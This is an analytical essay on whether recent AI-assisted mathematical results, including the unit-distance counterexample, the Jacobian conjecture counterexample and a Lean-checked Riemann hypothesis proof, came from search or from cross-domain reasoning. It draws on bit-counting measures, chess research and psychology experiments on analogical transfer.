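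A program that scored arrangements by counting unit distances would probably have discarded the idea behind the new construction. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's math breakthrough played to AI's strengths* shows a small arrangement, built in a similar way, with 1,345 points and 5,916 unit distances. Erdős's method gets 7,632 unit distances from a grid of only 1,296 points. The new construction has more unit distances than the grid only when the number of points is very large, so a search like AlphaEvolve's, run on sets of a thousand points, would have kept the grid.

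The algebra also gives few early signs of progress. Sawin explains that the natural way to generalise Erdős's grid is to pick one other number field and let the points fill a larger and larger region. He found that this gives Erdős's bound again, whichever field one picks. A mathematician who tries several fields one at a time therefore sees no improvement and has no reason to try a whole sequence. The successful version lets the degree grow and holds the size limit fixed. The lack of early improvement is good evidence that the model did more than keep whichever changes raised a score. It could still have tried many constructions and worked each one out far enough to see whether it failed.

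Several of the mathematicians thought this kind of persistence mattered. Jacob Tsimerman had briefly looked for a counterexample himself, using families of fields whose degree stayed bounded. He thought of letting the degree grow, but found the prospect "very scary" because such constructions are hard to think through and often fail. They require choosing how big the primes and the region should be and how completely the primes should split, and some of these choices conflict. He suggested that AI systems may have an edge because they can work on such constructions for longer. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* likewise points out that few people would follow such a tedious path without some hint of success.

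According to Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that catalogues Erdős's problems, a human discoverer would have had to be a good mathematician who spent serious time on the problem, tried to disprove something Erdős believed, persisted with other number fields, and knew class field theory well enough to see that existing theorems could finish the argument. A company can supply the time and persistence by running a model for longer. Recognising that a theory from another field already contains the missing piece is closer to cross-domain reasoning, and extra attempts alone would not supply it.

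OpenAI's follow-up measurements help to separate luck from ability. After verifying the first proof, the company tested how often its models solved the problem with varying amounts of computing. According to Understanding AI, OpenAI's chart shows that the internal model succeeded only half of the time at the largest token budget. At that rate, four independent runs would produce at least one proof about 94% of the time, so the result was not a rare accident. But the rate does not show how much the model searched within each trace, or how many runs came before the first success.

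OpenAI also selected the problem, running the model on a collection of Erdős problems and announcing the one that stood out. Daniel Litt, who checked the proof early on, observed that the best autonomous AI mathematics so far had come from trying whole lists of problems. Melanie Matchett Wood added that one success does not show all the times an AI claimed a proof and was wrong. Those missing failures matter for predicting how often the model will produce a similar result, but they matter less for working out how it solved this problem, because a successful run could contain excellent reasoning even if a hundred runs on other problems failed.

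Wood also asked whether the model was recalling earlier work. Its paper did not properly cite several closely related works. Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh had used a similar counting argument for a different purpose. Farshid Hajir, Christian Maire and Ravi Ramakrishna had built towers with infinitely many suitable primes, and earlier researchers had used class field towers to construct codes and to pack spheres. The missing citations are not evidence that the model worked independently of these sources, because it has in some sense seen all of them. Readers would assume that a human author who left them out had not known them.

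The original proof is clumsy in ways that count against direct copying. The model used many primes where one is enough, and it controlled them with a delicate argument that an existing theorem makes unnecessary. It also chose a type of tower that is slightly more awkward than the alternative. A ready-made source would probably have been neater. Most likely, the model knew the pieces and worked out the combination itself. The step from number theory to geometry was also smaller than it sounds, because mathematicians already used the same towers in geometry, for sphere packing.

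Timothy Gowers at first misheard the news and thought the model had proved Erdős right, which seemed to require a major new idea. He was relieved to learn that it had found a counterexample, because he could imagine a computer trying lots of things and getting lucky, though he stressed that he was not claiming this had happened. He later guessed that an expert would have needed only a few hints to find the proof. Understanding AI reports that GPT-5.5, a weaker public model, also succeeded after a small hint.

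Wood believes that if someone had assembled the same experts a month earlier and asked them to find a counterexample, they would have found one in about the time they spent studying the model's solution. If she is right, much of the difficulty lay in deciding that a counterexample was worth looking for. Shankar credited the model's heavy focus on counterexamples to some mix of good intuition, willingness to try long shots and a built-in preference for constructions. When a conjecture is true, a model with good intuition should switch to looking for a proof, whereas one with a fixed preference would waste most of its effort looking for counterexamples that don't exist. Running the same model on a mixture of true and false conjectures, all recently settled and absent from its training data, would distinguish intuition from a fixed preference.

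OpenAI released only an abridged version of the trace. An evaluator would need the full version to count the constructions the model dropped before reaching the towers and to see how soon it dropped each one.

### The Jacobian conjecture

A polynomial map in three variables takes three numbers and returns three numbers, each given by a polynomial in the inputs. Its Jacobian determinant measures how the map stretches volume around each point. If the determinant is not zero at a point, the map is invertible close to that point, so different inputs near it go to different outputs. The Jacobian conjecture was that if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, the whole map is invertible, so no two inputs share an output.

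In July 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a counterexample. Writing u for 1 + xy, the three outputs are:

- u³z + y²u(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3xu²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The determinant is −2 everywhere. Yet the map sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0).

*A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), a post on Terence Tao's blog What's new, considers how someone could have found the counterexample. The map has degree seven, so its Jacobian determinant could have degree as high as 18, and every coefficient except the constant term must be zero. Tao counted 1,299 equations to satisfy, while a polynomial of degree seven has only 120 free coefficients. He concluded that brute force was very unlikely to find such a map.

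Both numbers need adjusting. Tao's formula gives 1,329 equations, and the 120 coefficients are for only one of the map's three polynomials. That makes 1,329 equations in 360 unknowns, which is still hopeless for a blind search.

However, someone who guessed the map's symmetry in advance could narrow the search to very few terms. Multiplying x by any nonzero number t, dividing y by t and dividing z by t² multiplies the three outputs by 1/t², 1/t and t, respectively. The search could ignore every term that breaks this symmetry.

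| Maps considered | Free coefficients | Equations to satisfy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All maps of degree up to seven | 360 | 1,329 |
| Only maps with the symmetry | 26 | 36 |

There are still more equations than unknowns, but a computer algebra program could plausibly handle a system of this size. Tao's count therefore rules out a search with no insight, but not a good guess about the form of the map followed by heavy computation. Having more equations than unknowns also doesn't make solutions rare. For example, the map that adds y⁷ to x and leaves y and z unchanged satisfies all 1,329 equations, though it is invertible and so is not a counterexample.

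Tao's post also gives a geometric explanation, which mathematicians worked out after the announcement. In outline, it has four steps:

1. Multiply a linear polynomial by a quadratic one to get a cubic. A typical cubic has three linear factors, so there are three ways to split it into a linear and a quadratic part. Three inputs therefore share one output.
2. Doubling the linear part and halving the quadratic part leaves the product unchanged. To remove this freedom, fix the value of the resultant, a number that is zero only if the two parts have a common root.
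3. Since the two parts now never have a common root, a small change to the cubic cannot blur which root belongs to the linear part. Nearby inputs therefore have different outputs.
4. The possible inputs now form a curved four-dimensional space. Restrict the cubics to a flat three-dimensional slice, and check whether the inputs that remain are ordinary three-dimensional space in disguise.

Up to symmetry there are only three kinds of slice, and one of them works. Tao called this last step a miracle and said he had no completely satisfactory geometric reason for it. After a simple change of coordinates, the result is the map Alpöge announced.

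An agent that had thought of multiplying polynomials would have needed to test only three cases, which would be a good example of directed reasoning. But people worked out this explanation afterwards, so it shows only that the route existed. In *Jacobian Conjecture*, Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen started from the finished formula and found that some simple properties explain which terms appear in it, but not their coefficients. This is consistent with an agent guessing the form of the map and computing the rest, but it is weak support because Tao's route also produces the coefficients.

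Public descriptions of the session are brief. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, was working on the problem during the World Cup final on 19 July. Alpöge announced the result the next day. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) recounts that the announcement credited the mathematician Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Claude with "work leading to the map". That wording could describe a single chain of inference, a long series of computer algebra runs, or a conversation in which Alpöge supplied the form. Ramos and colleagues verified the map in a proof assistant, but the result would have been the same in all three cases.

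The order of events in the session's log would probably show which method Claude used. If cubics and their factors came up before the formula did, Claude reasoned its way to the map. If Claude tried one family of polynomials after another, passing each to an equation solver, it found the map mostly by computation. It would still deserve some credit for choosing the families, which could be counted in the log.

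### The Riemann hypothesis

The zeta function encodes the prime numbers. In 1859, Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all of its zeros, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a single line. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) explains that this would give the tightest possible bound on how far the number of primes up to a given size can be from its expected value.

On 20 November 2026, Alpöge released a proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The proof was written entirely in code for the proof assistant Lean, and the Lean community certified it within a day. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, compiled all 175,187 files and confirmed the result with a second, independently written checker.

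Most of what we know about the division of labour comes from Alpöge's own statement, which *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length. Alpöge wrote that he steered the work towards combining two quite different ideas, both present in a simpler "toy setting", and then guided it to the corresponding situation for the real problem. From that point, he said, Claude far outpaced him.

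The work built on an analogy with function fields, which are number systems made from polynomials. Mathematicians proved the counterpart of the Riemann hypothesis for function fields long ago, and one proof uses a method by Sergei Stepanov. To show that an equation has few solutions, Stepanov constructed a polynomial for which every solution is a zero repeated many times. A polynomial of degree D has at most D zeros, counting repeats. If each of N solutions is a zero repeated M times, then N × M is at most D, so N is at most D/M, and a larger M gives a better bound.

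Mathematicians detect repeated zeros by differentiating, but whole numbers have no obvious derivative. Alpöge and Claude replaced the repeats with a chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another, with each link replacing one repeat. For a weighted count of primes up to X, Claude suggested a chain of √X links. Alpöge singled out this detail and expected it to astonish other mathematicians.

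On this account, a person found the analogy between function fields and whole numbers, and Claude carried it much further than he could have. By the definitions used here, finding the analogy was human cross-domain reasoning, and it guided all the later work. Of Claude's contributions, the √X proposal is the most likely to have required insight. But Alpöge's description doesn't show whether Claude inferred this length from how the pieces had to balance or found it by trying, say, fifty lengths.

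Alpöge is also not an independent witness. He has said that Claude compiled the project's timeline, and that he was partly paraphrasing a machine-written summary for the parts outside his expertise. The timeline runs from 6 October to 16 November. It begins with OpenAI's announcement of a related result about a Stepanov determinant, so OpenAI's mathematics also contributed to the starting point.

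Gary Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, argued that current AI could not have found the proof on its own, and that Alpöge's guidance over months was critical. An earlier attempt gives this some support, because Claude failed then without Alpöge's guidance and later succeeded with it. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* reports that an unreleased research version of Claude made significant progress on a related question about primes. Anthropic described this as an unintended by-product of a request concerning the Riemann hypothesis itself, which Claude could not resolve.

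This is a poor experiment because more than the guidance changed. By November, OpenAI's determinant result was available, and the model and computing budget may have been different too. Grey Enlightenment's *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026) notes that Alpöge has not disclosed how much of Anthropic's computing power he used. Marcus may well be right about the proof that exists, but one failed attempt is not enough to support "could not have."

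For now, the proof itself is of little help in telling whether the result came from search or from reasoning across fields. In March, Tao said that proving the hypothesis would surely take either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between two areas, and either would be a sign of something beyond routine search. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio told Quanta Magazine that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years, according to the summary in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026). Such breadth could come from connecting distant ideas, or from trying one known tool after another until something worked. According to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026), the proof is still too long, broad and rough for anyone to say whether it contains ideas that will be useful elsewhere.

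Rubinstein's 265-page draft explaining the argument, written with the help of three AI systems, is far from complete. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality, then reduces that inequality to thirteen further statements, none of which it proves outright. A version of the proof with about 76,000 lines appeared five days after the original, so the original's 17 million lines were mostly due to how it was written and are weak evidence of how hard the proof was to find.

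Lean may also have shaped the search. When Lean rejects a faulty step, the model can try to correct it, and thousands of rejections could have guided Claude towards steps that work. Alternatively, the two of them could have settled the argument first and used Lean only to write it down. The dated sequence of Lean errors would distinguish these cases, because errors in the main idea would lead to changes of strategy, while errors in the write-up would lead to local repairs.

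To measure Alpöge's contribution, Anthropic could give the same version of Claude only the toy setting and the function-field analogy, with no access to the finished proof. If Claude completed the argument in a few runs, Alpöge's main contribution would have been the starting idea. If it stalled, Anthropic could add his later interventions one at a time, in the order he made them, until it succeeded.

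## Measuring how much of a result came from search

An evaluator can use success rates alone to measure, in the same unit, how much the proposer and the search around it each contributed. The calculation makes simplifying assumptions that often don't hold in real runs, but it shows which facts about a run matter.

### Splitting a result into bits

Suppose a proposer solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. Researchers call this probability "coverage", or pass@k. When p is small, 1/p attempts give a coverage of about 63%, and 3/p attempts give about 95%.

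Measuring how much the proposer narrowed the options requires something to compare it with. Let p0 be the success rate of a reference generator, such as a program that writes random legal code. Then 1/p0 = (p/p0) × (1/p). The first factor is how many times likelier success becomes when the proposer replaces the reference generator. The second is the average number of attempts the proposer still needs. Taking logarithms to base 2 turns the product into a sum:

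log2(1/p0) = log2(p/p0) + log2(1/p)

The left side is the number of bits needed to find the answer, where each bit halves the possibilities. The first term on the right is the number of bits that came from the proposer, and the second is the number that came from selection among its attempts. The table compares two proposers on a problem where p0 is 2^−40, or about one in a trillion.

| Generator | Chance per attempt | Bits from proposer | Bits from selection | Average attempts needed | Attempts for 99% coverage |
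| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reference | 2^−40 | 0 | 40 | 1.1 trillion | 5.1 trillion |
| Weaker proposer | 2^−10 | 30 | 10 | 1,024 | about 4,700 |
| Stronger proposer | 1/2 | 39 | 1 | 2 | 7 |

Even the weaker proposer does most of the narrowing of possible answers, although it fails about a thousand times for each success. OpenAI's internal model resembles the stronger proposer. At its largest token budget, it solved the unit distance problem about half the time, so choosing among its attempts added only about one bit of information.

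### How much selection can add

Making k independent attempts can raise the chance of success by at most a factor of k, so selecting among them can supply at most log2 k bits. A million attempts can supply about 20 bits, but often supply fewer.

In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n answers and a scoring function picks the best. Researchers measure the effect of this selection with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For each answer, they divide its probability with selection by its probability without selection and take the logarithm, then average over the answers that selection produces. Many papers give the result as log n − (n − 1)/n, in natural logarithms.

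The formula is exact when scores are continuous and never tie. An answer that beats a fraction u of all possible answers is n × u^(n−1) times as likely to come out of best-of-n as out of a single draw. Averaging the logarithm of that factor over the winners gives the formula.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that the formula is in general only an upper bound. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) extended the bound to a wider class of generators. The gap between the formula and the true divergence can be large when a checker only passes or fails answers. In the first paper's example, a model has two equally likely outputs, one good and one bad. The true divergence never exceeds one bit, while the formula grows without limit as more answers are sampled.

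The same thing happens to the weaker proposer in the table. After about a million attempts, the formula gives 18.6 bits, but the true divergence has levelled off at 10. Once success is almost certain, further attempts cost money without increasing the divergence. An evaluator who calculated the contribution of selection from the number of attempts alone would overstate it by nearly a factor of two.

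Guided search can also do much better than independent attempts. Suppose the missing ten bits are ten separate choices, each with a 50% chance of being right, and the checker can confirm each choice before the next. The search then needs about 20 attempts on average, compared with 1,024 if the checker can only check the complete answer. In the runs that Pelleriti and colleagues recorded, 100 iterations typically led to a chain of six edits. If each edit took 16 tries, selection supplied four bits six times, or 24 bits in all, while 100 independent attempts could have supplied at most 6.6. A short log is therefore weak evidence against search when the checker can reward partial progress, but it is better evidence on a problem like unit distance, where the algebra gives few early signs of success.

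The checker's error rate sets another limit. Suppose it accepts every correct answer, but also 1% of wrong ones. In 1,024 attempts by the weaker proposer, the checker accepts about one correct answer and ten wrong ones, so about 91% of the accepted answers are wrong. For the stronger proposer, only 1% are wrong. A checker with this error rate can supply at most about 6.6 bits, however many candidates it checks, so guided search depends heavily on a reliable checker.

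### Optimization power

In 2008, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a measure he called optimization power, which corresponds to the total on the left side of the equation. In *Optimization*, he calculates it by ranking the possible outcomes by the process's preference ordering, then finding the fraction ranked at least as high as the one achieved. If that fraction is one in a million, the process exerted about 20 bits of optimization power.

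This total does not distinguish search from reasoning. Both proposers in the table reach the same 40-bit target, and so would the reference generator, given a trillion attempts. A reader commenting on the essay pointed out that exhaustive search usually gets the best score if the resources used are ignored. In the essay itself, Yudkowsky had suggested dividing the power by those resources, and he defined intelligence as efficient optimization.

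The weaker proposer achieves 0.04 bits per attempt and the stronger one 20, which is 512 times as many. But the stronger proposer may write more on each attempt. If it writes 512 times as much text, the two achieve the same number of bits per token, and the stronger one's advantage may come from searching inside its reasoning trace.

### Hints as a measure of difficulty

Gowers has suggested a measure that uses a human expert as the starting point. It adapts Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a given string. *On information content in certain objects* (2023) explains that a string of n zeros contains at most about log2 n bits, while a random string of length n almost surely contains about n.

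In his contribution to the paper by Alon and colleagues, Gowers describes "Kolmogorov complexity modulo experts", which measures the difficulty of a proof by the length, in bits, of the shortest hint that would let experts reconstruct it. He then objects that an expert could do without a k-bit hint by trying all 2^k possible hints. He therefore suggests measuring difficulty by something like 2^k + t, where t is the time needed to finish the proof with the hint. A hint that spells out the whole proof makes t small but 2^k enormous, so the best hint balances the two terms.

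Gowers notes that this version still ignores the time it takes to explore the possible hints. One way to include it is to adapt Leonid Levin's time-weighted version of Kolmogorov complexity, which adds the length of a program to the base-2 logarithm of its running time. For hints, the sum is k + log2 t, which ranks them in the same order as 2^k × t. The table compares the two approaches for an invented problem.

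| Hint given | Hours to finish (t) | 2^k + t | 2^k × t |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 100,000 | 100,001 | 100,000 |
| 5 bits | 500 | 532 | 16,000 |
| 12 bits | 20 | 4,116 | 81,920 |

Both approaches favour the five-bit hint, but they give very different totals. An expert who spent 500 hours on each of the 32 possible hints would need 16,000 hours. The sum of 532 hours is realistic only if the expert can recognise a wrong hint within about an hour. Most real problems will fall in between, depending on how soon the expert can tell that a hint is wrong.

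For the unit distance problem, Gowers offered three sample hints:

1. Look for a counterexample.
2. Take the best known construction and generalise it.
3. Try a sequence of number fields of increasing degree, but keep the size of the primes bounded.

The third hint came from Sawin, who thought it would help a great deal but probably would not reduce the rest of the proof to an exercise. Gowers imagined a "hint book" that gives the shortest codes to the most commonly useful hints. The first hint might take a single bit, with 0 for a counterexample and 1 for a proof.

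He argued that this hint was worth more than one bit because it was surprising. He had thought a little about the problem, and it had never occurred to him to try to disprove the conjecture. If experts would have tried the suggested approach unprompted with probability q, the hint is worth log2(1/q) bits. If that probability were 1/32, "look for a counterexample" would be worth five bits.

This also deals with his objection that some short hints come from a very different area of mathematics. A theorem's name may be only a few words long, but if a geometer would think of using the theorem once in a thousand tries, the hint is worth about ten bits. The same hint is worth only one bit for a number theorist, who might think of it half the time. Cross-domain reasoning should therefore save many bits compared with specialists in the problem's own field, and far fewer compared with specialists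 in the field that supplied the idea.

Larry Guth and Nets Katz proved a result about a related Erdős problem, the number of distinct distances among n points. Gowers expected that finding their proof would take a much longer sequence of hints than finding the unit distance disproof, because their proof used several surprising ideas. He called this wild speculation, and it is hard to test on people because an expert who has seen the proof cannot forget it.

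Models are easier to test. An evaluator could give the hints one at a time to a model trained before the proof appeared and record its success rate after each. A hint that raises the rate from 1 in 1,024 to 1 in 16 supplies six bits. The same test can measure how much a human steered the model, because each piece of advice in a prompt is a hint. Further exploration can sometimes replace hints. In *Stellar Colosseum* (2026), for example, a system of many agents built on Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the central architecture of the unit distance solution over 15 rounds.

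### Stored knowledge and search in chess

Researchers in computer chess studied a similar trade-off decades earlier. According to *A Gamut of Games* (Schaeffer, 2001), Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second in its 1997 match against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, who examined about two. Deep Blue won narrowly, so Kasparov's knowledge of chess nearly made up for a hundred-million-fold difference in search, or about 27 doublings. These doublings are not bits in the earlier sense, because the positions in a chess search are not independent attempts to find a good move.

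Allen Newell graphed the trade-off between knowledge and search in *Unified Theories of Cognition* (1990), building on work by Hans Berliner and Carl Ebeling, who developed the chess machine Hitech. One axis shows how much knowledge a system has prepared in advance, and the other shows how much it searches when it faces a problem. Each curve joins combinations that perform equally well. A human expert and a chess machine can be at opposite ends of the same curve, so we can't tell which is which from their results alone.

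*Search Versus Knowledge in Game-Playing Programs Revisited* (Junghanns and Schaeffer, 1997) examined the trade-off between search and knowledge in chess, Othello and checkers. A program needs no search if its knowledge is perfect, and no knowledge if its search is complete. Earlier chess studies had suggested that each extra level of search depth adds about the same playing strength. Junghanns and Schaeffer argued that these findings were misleading and reflected the properties of chess and chess programs. If they are right, an evaluator who measures how much search a model's knowledge saves in one field should not assume the same saving in another.

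### Where the bit count can mislead

The proposer's share depends on the choice of p0. Compared with the original reference generator, the weaker proposer contributes 30 of the 40 bits, or 75%. Compared with a better reference generator, with p0 = 2^−20, it contributes 10 of 20 bits, or half. If the reference is an expert who succeeds once in 256 tries, the proposer contributes −2 bits because it narrows the options less well than the expert does.

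Other measures of this kind have the same problem. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* reviews several and assumes a default distribution of outcomes, which can describe either what would happen without the agent or what would follow from some default action. *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* quotes Doug Lenat and the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum, who defined intelligence as the ability to quickly find an adequate solution in what looks to observers like an immense search space. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky uses a similar point to explain why people are unimpressed by solutions that seem obvious to them. They find such solutions without effort, so they assign them a high p0, even if a chimpanzee would never find them.

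The number of bits left to selection does not depend on p0. In all three comparisons, the weaker proposer leaves ten bits to selection and the stronger one leaves nine fewer. These bit counts are therefore safer to report than a percentage.

The number of bits that selection supplied is hard to measure when an agent has reached a result only once. If the first success comes on attempt 1,000, the 95% confidence interval for the chance of success per attempt runs from about 1 in 40,000 to 1 in 270. Selection could therefore have supplied from about 8 to 15 bits. More runs on the same problem would narrow the range.

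Search inside an attempt is a more serious problem because it can reverse the conclusion. Suppose each idea that the weaker proposer considers has a 1 in 1,024 chance of working. If the same model works through 710 ideas in one long trace and reliably recognises the right one, its chance of success per attempt rises to one half, which makes it the stronger proposer in the table. The calculation then gives it 39 bits, although nine of them came from search that moved from the scaffold into the trace.

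An evaluator with the full trace could correct for this by counting ideas instead of attempts, though the count would miss any search the model didn't write down. Gowers saw no obvious sign in the trace for the unit distance problem that the model explores hints much less efficiently than people do, but he acknowledged that there might be a lot of additional thought behind each written step.

### Counting what the model already knew

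A model that has memorised the answer succeeds on nearly every attempt, so the calculation assigns almost all 40 bits to the proposer. It would assign the same amount if the model had worked the answer out. In Newell's graph, both memorised answers and general principles count as prepared knowledge. For example, a chess program's stored opening moves are prepared knowledge because the program can play them well without analysis.

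In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet argued that skill at a task is a poor sign of intelligence, because developers can produce almost any level of skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system gains skill across a range of tasks. Roughly, the score rises with how much the tasks differ from what the system has already seen, and falls with the amount of prior knowledge and experience the system needed.

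Suppose two models each solve a problem half the time, but one learned from ten loosely related proofs and the other from ten thousand, including a near-copy of the answer. The bit calculation gives both the same score, while Chollet's measure gives the first a higher one. His formula does not count the computation a system uses to solve a task, so it does not penalise heavy search. An evaluator would also need to report the number of attempts and the length of the traces.

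Chollet's formula also can't be calculated exactly, because it uses Kolmogorov complexity, which no program can compute in general. For a large language model, even a rough estimate would require knowing which parts of the training data bear on the problem. An evaluator can partly avoid this by comparing the success rate p on the original problem with p on an altered version that needs the same idea. If p falls from 1/2 to 1/1,024, nine of the bits credited to the proposer depended on details of the original. The model may have memorised the original, but the altered problem could also be harder.

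## How people carry ideas from one field to another

Psychologists have studied for decades how people solve a problem with an idea from somewhere else, and their experiments give an evaluator a way to find out where an attempt at cross-domain reasoning fails. In analogical transfer, a person uses the relations in a known case (the source) to solve a new one (the target). Transfer is spontaneous if nobody has told the person that the source is relevant. Novick and Holyoak (1991), in *Mathematical Problem Solving by Analogy*, divide the process into four stages:

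1. Retrieval: the target reminds the person of a source in memory.
2. Mapping: the person works out which parts of the two cases correspond.
3. Adaptation: the person changes the source's solution so that it works for the target.
4. Learning: the person forms a schema, a general pattern that covers both cases and may help with later ones.

A failure at any of the first three stages can look the same from outside, because the person simply doesn't produce the solution.

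### Shared relations and surface likeness

Dedre Gentner's structure-mapping theory, published in 1983, explains what makes two cases analogous. Someone drawing an analogy pairs each object in one case with one object in the other, so that the relations among the first set of objects also hold among the second. The paired objects don't have to look alike.

Gentner, Rattermann and Forbus (1993), in *The Roles of Similarity in Transfer*, used stories that separate relations from looks. In one, a hunter whose arrows have no feathers shoots at a hawk called Karla and misses. Karla realises that he wants her feathers and gives him some, and he promises never to shoot at a hawk again. Two other stories resemble this one in different ways:

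- A small country makes the world's smartest computers. A neighbour attacks it, but the missiles are badly aimed. The country offers to sell the neighbour some computers, and the neighbour promises never to attack again.
- An eagle gives a sportsman some tail feathers so that he will promise never to attack eagles. He later shoots her with a bolt that carries her own feathers.

The first story is the analogy. Karla corresponds to the small country, the hunter to the neighbour and the feathers to the computers. In both Karla's story and this one, a failed attack leads to a gift, which leads to peace. The second story, like Karla's, has a bird, a hunter and feathers, but the gift comes before the attack and fails to prevent it.

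The theory distinguishes attributes of objects (having wings), relations between objects (one attacks another) and higher-order relations between those relations (the gift causes the promise). It predicts that people prefer matches in which higher-order relations connect the other relations, because such matches support inferences. For example, someone who knew Karla's story and the first half of the computer story could guess how the computer story ends. The Structure-Mapping Engine automated this matching.

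### The radiation problem

Gick and Holyoak (1980), in *Analogical Problem Solving*, tested whether people could use an analogy from a distant field to solve a problem. They used a problem by the psychologist Karl Duncker, in which a patient has an inoperable stomach tumour. Rays strong enough to destroy the tumour would also destroy the healthy tissue in their path, while weaker rays would harm neither. The best-known solution is to aim many weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour. Only two of Duncker's 42 subjects reached it, both after prompting.

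The source was a story about a general who wants to capture a fortress. Many roads lead to it, but a large force would set off the mines on them. He divides his army into small groups and sends each down a different road so that they all arrive at the same time.

| What people received | Number of people | Gave the converging-rays solution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No story | 50 | 8% |
| The story to refer back to, with a hint to use it | 47 | 76% |
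| The story memorised along with two unrelated ones, with a hint | 12 | 92% |
| The same three stories, without a hint | 15 | 20% |
| The story memorised alone, before a hint | 17 | 41% |
| The same 17 people, including those who succeeded after a hint | 17 | 76% |

The people who got the hint after memorising three stories were told only that one of the stories might help, not which one or how. Those who got no hint remembered the fortress story just as well. Three of them succeeded, but two of the three gave incomplete solutions and said they had not considered the stories, so perhaps only one person in fifteen noticed the analogy. Extra time does not explain the later successes of people who memorised only the fortress story. In a control group of ten who read an unrelated story between attempts, one person found the solution before reading it and nobody did afterwards. Bauernschmidt has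 since replicated the benefit of the hint in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory*.

The 1980 study also varied the general's solution to see whether people's answers would change with it. When the general found a road without mines, 70% of readers suggested sending the rays down an open passage such as the oesophagus, compared with 20% of other participants. When he dug a tunnel, 80% suggested an operation, compared with 43% of other participants, although the problem rules out surgery. If a person's answer copies the source even where doing so leads to a mistake, that is good evidence that the person is using the source.

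People who read the original story and received the hint also proposed fewer other solutions, an average of 1.17 compared with 2.12 for people without a story. Directed reasoning is supposed to narrow the options in this way, but the tunnel story shows that a misleading source can narrow them towards the wrong answer.

### Why people miss the right source

Gentner, Rattermann and Forbus measured retrieval without asking anyone to solve a problem. In their second experiment, students read 32 stories. A week later they read 20 new ones and wrote down any earlier story that came to mind. Other students rated pairs of stories from 1 to 5 on how well one would support inferences about the other.

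| What the new story shared with the old one | Old story recalled | Soundness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Objects, events and causal structure | 56% | 4.41 |
| Events and causal structure (the analogy) | 12% | 4.16 |
| Objects and events | 53% | 2.70 |
| Events only | 9% | 2.58 |

Shared objects made recall more than four times as likely but hardly affected soundness. Shared causal structure increased soundness but hardly affected recall. In the next experiment, even stories that shared only their objects prompted more recall (17%) than analogies did (7%). In a fourth experiment, people could use causal structure to choose between possible matches, so they had not simply forgotten it. They could recognise a good analogy when they saw one, but they seldom recalled one.

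To explain this, Gentner and colleagues proposed a model called MAC/FAC, for "many are called but few are chosen". A fast first stage retrieves many memories with similar content, and a slower second stage compares their structure with the target's. These stages are much like a proposer and a checker. If the model is right, even a solution by analogy starts with a search through remembered cases.

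Surface similarity can also help when it happens to lead to the right source. Holyoak and Koh (1987), in *Surface and structural similarity in analogical transfer*, tested 21 psychology students whose textbook explained the radiation problem. Three to seven days after discussing it in class, the students tried to work out how to mend the filament of a sealed light bulb with a laser that would break the glass at full power. Without any hint, 81% suggested converging beams, compared with 10% of students whose textbooks left the problem out. Lasers resemble X-rays much more than an army does, which probably helped the students remember the radiation problem.

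A 1988 study by Laura Novick suggests that knowing a field helps people check the cases they remember more than it helps them think of the right cases first. Novick gave novices and experts in mathematics a target problem after a set of study problems. Some study problems looked like the target but needed a different method, and others looked different but needed the same method. According to Gentner and colleagues, both groups often thought of the misleading lookalikes first, but the experts rejected them sooner. Novick measured expertise by scores on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college admissions test, so her experts were not necessarily research mathematicians.

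### Learning a schema from two sources

People use a distant idea more readily after they have seen it in two different settings. Gick and Holyoak (1983), in *Schema induction and analogical transfer*, had some people read the fortress story and another story with the same solution, in which firefighters put out a blaze from several sides. They also had these people describe how the two stories were alike. This group solved the radiation problem more often than people who had read only one relevant story, both before and after a hint. People who described the common pattern better were more likely to apply it to the new problem.

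Catrambone and Holyoak (1989) suggest two ways a general rule might help people solve a new problem. The rule may fit the problem better than either story does, or it may make the stories easier to find and apply. Adding a sentence that stated the principle did little for people with one story but helped those with two, and FORRT's *Schema induction and analogical transfer* lists a successful 2023 replication of the benefit for people with two stories. Gentner, Loewenstein and Thompson (2003), in *Learning and Transfer*, found that comparing cases also helped novices learn negotiation strategies, so the benefit is not limited to puzzles.

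An agent that has already seen an idea in several fields may apply it to a new one without recalling any particular source. To find out whether the agent made the connection between fields itself, an evaluator would need to know whether its training data already contained the general rule.

### How far an idea travels

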